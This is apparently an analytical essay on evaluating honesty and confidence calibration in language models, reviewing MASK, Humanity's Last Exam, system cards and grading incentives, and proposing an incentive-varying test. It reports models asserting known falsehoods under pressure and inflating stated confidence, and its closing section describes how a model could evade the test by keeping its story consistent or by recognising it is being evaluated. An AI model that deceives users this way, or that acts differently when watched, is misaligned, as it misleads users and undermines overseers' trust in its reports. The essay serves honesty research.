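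MASK compares one fixed answer with another, so it can't measure degrees of belief. A model that assigns 55% probability to "below 105 feet" and always gives its likelier answer will answer "below" every time and pass the consistency check. If it answers "above" under pressure, MASK records the same lie as it would for a model that was 99% sure. A model that instead varies its answers in proportion to an 80% belief will give the same answer three times in a row only 52% of the time, and MASK will otherwise classify it as having no belief. If pressure raises a model's confidence in "below" from 69% to 95%, MASK records no lie, because the answer is "below" both times.

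The scoring also favours models with little knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B, with an accuracy of 23%, had the lowest lie rate in the full results, 13.1%. It had few consistent beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the negative correlation between computing power and honesty became weaker. The correlation disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts an example as a lie if any of ten attempts contains a lie.

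Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether the models in such tests are trying to deceive anyone. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering expression, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models how plausible MASK's prompts were as deployment prompts. All except Gemma rated most groups of them much less plausible than real prompts, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself have biased the models' answers toward suspicion. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play from MASK, so the dispute is about whether they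 succeeded.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, the model was very hard to persuade otherwise. In MASK, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always ended the persona. If a prompt has changed the belief, an answer from a neutral conversation no longer shows what the model believed when it made the statement. Similarly, a prompt that introduces the model as a leading expert on lighthouses might raise its actual confidence along with the confidence it reports.

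A MASK score also isn't strong evidence of a model's skill at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deception game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. The paper presents this as a single exploratory comparison and does not claim that MASK predicts success in the game.

### Calibration error from exams

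Several exams publish a calibration error alongside accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from academics and other experts. The model writes an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in one reply. The published error is a root mean square, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. The first eight models had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73% and 89%, which Phan and colleagues take as a sign of hallucination.

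The confidence report is a stated probability with no second measure of belief, so it can't show whether a model is misreporting its confidence or is sincerely overconfident. The measured overconfidence also partly reflects how the organisers chose the questions. They advanced a question with an exact answer only if every screening model got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If an examiner keeps only the 200 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

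Selection probably doesn't account for most of the error. Four of the eight models were used in the screening, and their errors averaged 86%. The other four averaged 80.5%, although selection affects them too, because models tend to miss the same questions. The scoring also treats some formatting mistakes as certainty, because the judging model enters 100 when a reply contains no confidence.

Faulty questions also add to the calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the exam and tested Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. On the revised questions, the model's accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. The two changes are almost equal, as expected if the model's confidence stayed about the same and more of its answers matched the key. On the full exam, the calibration error fell from 56% to 49%.

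Other tests report stated confidence in ways that can suggest dishonesty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, models from six companies gave 167 wrong answers in the version with buried evidence, 120 of them with stated confidence above 80. But a calibrated model will also give many confident wrong answers if it is usually confident. If it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 40%, it will get 100 of the first group and 60 of the second wrong, so 62.5% of its errors will be confident ones. *ConfidenceBench* avoids this problem by applying the Brier score to every answer. Two of its 15 models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. It too uses only stated confidence, and leaves a comparison with token probabilities to future work.

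### Honesty in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Its honesty section treats factual hallucinations and MASK separately.

On factual questions, the model either answers from memory or abstains. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. A greater willingness to guess could produce this pattern without any change in belief. Suppose a model used to answer when it was at least 60% sure and now answers when it is at least 50% sure. If the extra answers are right 55% of the time, every 100 of them add 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Counts of answers and abstentions can't show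 whether the model became less sure, more willing to guess, or less candid.

Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It more often followed system-prompt instructions to assert claims it knew were false but judged to be low-harm. This is better evidence of misreporting than the abstention counts because it compares what the model said with what it knew. But it doesn't show how far the model meant to mislead users rather than just follow instructions, and it concerns claims rather than levels of confidence.

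*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the card counts calibration as part of honesty, along with truthfulness and non-deception. Including calibration makes sense as a goal for training, since an overconfident model misleads its users whether or not it is sincere. But the summary explains calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. That rule compares what a model says with its own confidence, $r$ with $b$, whereas calibration error compares $r$ with $f$. A sincere model with poor self-knowledge could follow the rule and still have a large calibration error.

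Rankings for hallucination have a similar ambiguity. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th for its "non-hallucination rate", which measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines 2. Another answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 30. The first answers wrongly on 80% of the questions it doesn't get right and the second on 50%, so the second ranks higher despite making nearly four times as many errors. The rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer, which matters for honesty, but it doesn't measure whether the model recognized its own ignorance.

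### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading teaches models to bluff. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is true even of a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam, which collects the model's confidence but ignores it in the accuracy score.

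Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 67%, so a prompt that combined 75% with 2 would contradict itself.) A model that is 69% sure about the lighthouse should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 75%.

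Earlier tests also penalised errors, but most didn't state the size of the penalty in the prompt. The right amount of guessing then depends on a penalty the model isn't given, and different models will suit different penalties. When the prompt states the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

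Their argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. If only the answer earns points, a model gains nothing by writing "95%" beside it instead of "69%", so something else must raise the number. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading but adds other causes of overconfidence. Training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are right, and fine-tuning often sharpens token probabilities. The paper also claims that models have no mechanism for distinguishing their own ignorance from ambiguity in the question. If so, new grading rules would make models abstain more often without helping them choose when. This last objection seems too strong, because the experiments with bets and probes suggest that capable models can predict their own errors to some useful degree.

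A more serious weakness is that Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't test whether new grading makes models more candid. They concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. These treat an error of one foot like an error of 100 feet and leave out hedges and requests for clarification. Threshold scoring also assumes that models apply the threshold correctly. In the experiment on declining to answer, GPT-4o was far more cautious than the threshold required. Such a model would lose points for excessive caution even if its estimates of its own accuracy were correct.

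Guessing isn't dishonest just because bad grading rules reward it. A student who guesses on an exam isn't lying to the examiner, who knows that the rules encourage guessing. But the same guess from a model can mislead a user who doesn't know that the model learned to answer under similar rules.

### Whether a gap between formats is a lie

A doctor who tells a patient that an operation is 95% certain to succeed, but bets a colleague at odds that imply 60%, has deceived the patient, and the difference in format is no excuse. There are reasons to judge a capable model in the same way. One hidden degree of belief predicts most of its reports and bets, so a report can misstate that belief. Probes find information about correctness that stated confidence leaves out. The errors can also favor the model, which tends to rate an answer higher when the prompt presents it as the model's own. If training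 reinforces high numbers because people like confident replies, the model gives those numbers because of their effect on readers. On this view, it makes no difference whether the model has anything like a conscious intention.

However, large gaps between confidence measures also appear where nobody gains from misreporting. Kim and Kang greatly raised the token probability of the same answers just by changing the text before them, and readers don't see that probability. Scales that start at 60 make a model's reports cluster. People give intervals that are too narrow even when they have no reason to mislead the experimenter. Some gaps make a model look less sure than it should be, which would not help it impress anyone. Any two imperfect measures of one belief will disagree, so an evaluator who treats every disagreement as a lie will call models dishonest when the real fault is a poorly designed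 scale.

Smith and colleagues distinguish an opossum, which plays dead by reflex, from a poker player, who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model's habit of writing "95%" could be as automatic as the opossum's reflex, whereas deception would depend on the effect of the report. The doctor's two numbers would move closer together if the doctor no longer gained anything from optimism, but a thermometer that reads two degrees too high does so for everyone. Known format effects are as large as most of the gaps that evaluators might find suspicious, so measurement error should be the default explanation until someone shows that the gap changes with the incentive.

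### A test that varies the incentive

*GRACE* (2025), a quiz benchmark that reveals clues one at a time, already has some of the parts an honesty evaluation needs. It scores both stated and token-based confidence, and it compares how readily models and human teams buzz in with right and wrong answers. An honesty evaluation would also give the model a reason to misreport its confidence.

In an honesty evaluation, the researcher should first collect one answer to each of several hundred questions and use those answers throughout, so that a change in confidence can't come from a change of answer. The best answers to use are those the model is moderately sure of, because a confidence of 99% has little room to rise. The researcher then asks the model for its confidence in each answer in two formats, such as a percentage and a choice among five ranges, following the reporting checklist for such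 comparisons.

A decision with stakes provides the separate measure of belief. The model chooses whether to submit or withdraw each answer under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, at confidence thresholds from 50% to 95%. The threshold at which it starts to withdraw an answer shows roughly how sure it is of that answer.

Every conversation opens with one of three notes. In the first, a client will renew a contract only if the reported confidence is high. In the second, the client will pay for further research only if it is low. The third mentions no client, so conversations that open with it show the usual gap between the formats. The notes must not tell the model what number to write, because it may then just be following an instruction, and they must not contain information about the answers. The model makes its decisions in separate conversations that open with the same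 notes, but the points depend only on whether the answer is right.

Let $r$ be the average reported confidence and $d$ the average confidence implied by the decisions. The effect of the incentive on the gap is

$$D=(r_{\text{high}}-r_{\text{low}})-(d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}),$$

where the subscripts show which kind of report pays. A constant bias in either measure cancels out, so it doesn't matter if the model is always too cautious about submitting answers. The table gives made-up results for a model whose reports average 80% and whose decisions imply 70% when there is no client.

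| Explanation | Report, high pays | Report, low pays | Decision, high pays | Decision, low pays | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference between formats | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| The notes change the belief | 85% | 75% | 75% | 65% | 0 |
| The report follows the incentive | 90% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 25 points |

The second reporting format guards against a narrower explanation. If $D$ is 25 points for percentages and zero for ranges, the notes probably affected how the model picks numbers rather than its willingness to mislead. The researcher needs an answer key only to find out whether the beliefs themselves are calibrated. The test also doesn't have to be very large. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 30 points across individual answers, 400 answers give a standard error of 1.5 points, so an average effect of 5 points would be clear.

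A positive $D$ could still come from role-play, with the model playing an eager consultant. Smith and colleagues suggest a way to investigate further, using the example of a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The equivalent test here adds a fourth note, in which the client will check every answer before deciding on the contract, so inflated confidence no longer helps. If the model's reports then fall back to 80%, they depend on what the client can be led to believe, but if they stay at 90%, the mention of a contract is probably enough to raise them.

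The same design could test whether training for honesty works. *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat* describes a version of GPT-5 that follows its answer with a second report, which lists its uncertainties and any instructions it broke. OpenAI rewards this report for honesty alone, so admitting to cheating raises the reward. If $D$ were large for the confidence stated in the main answer and near zero for the confidence stated in the confession, the separate reward would have removed the incentive to misreport, at least in the confession.

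The test can also miss dishonesty. A model that gives up points to keep its story consistent will bet in line with its inflated report, and will look like a model whose belief has changed. Larger penalties discourage this only if losing points affects how the model behaves. A model may also recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how graders will judge it, and its revised text warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A $D$ near zero is therefore evidence of honesty only under the incentives in the notes, and only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.
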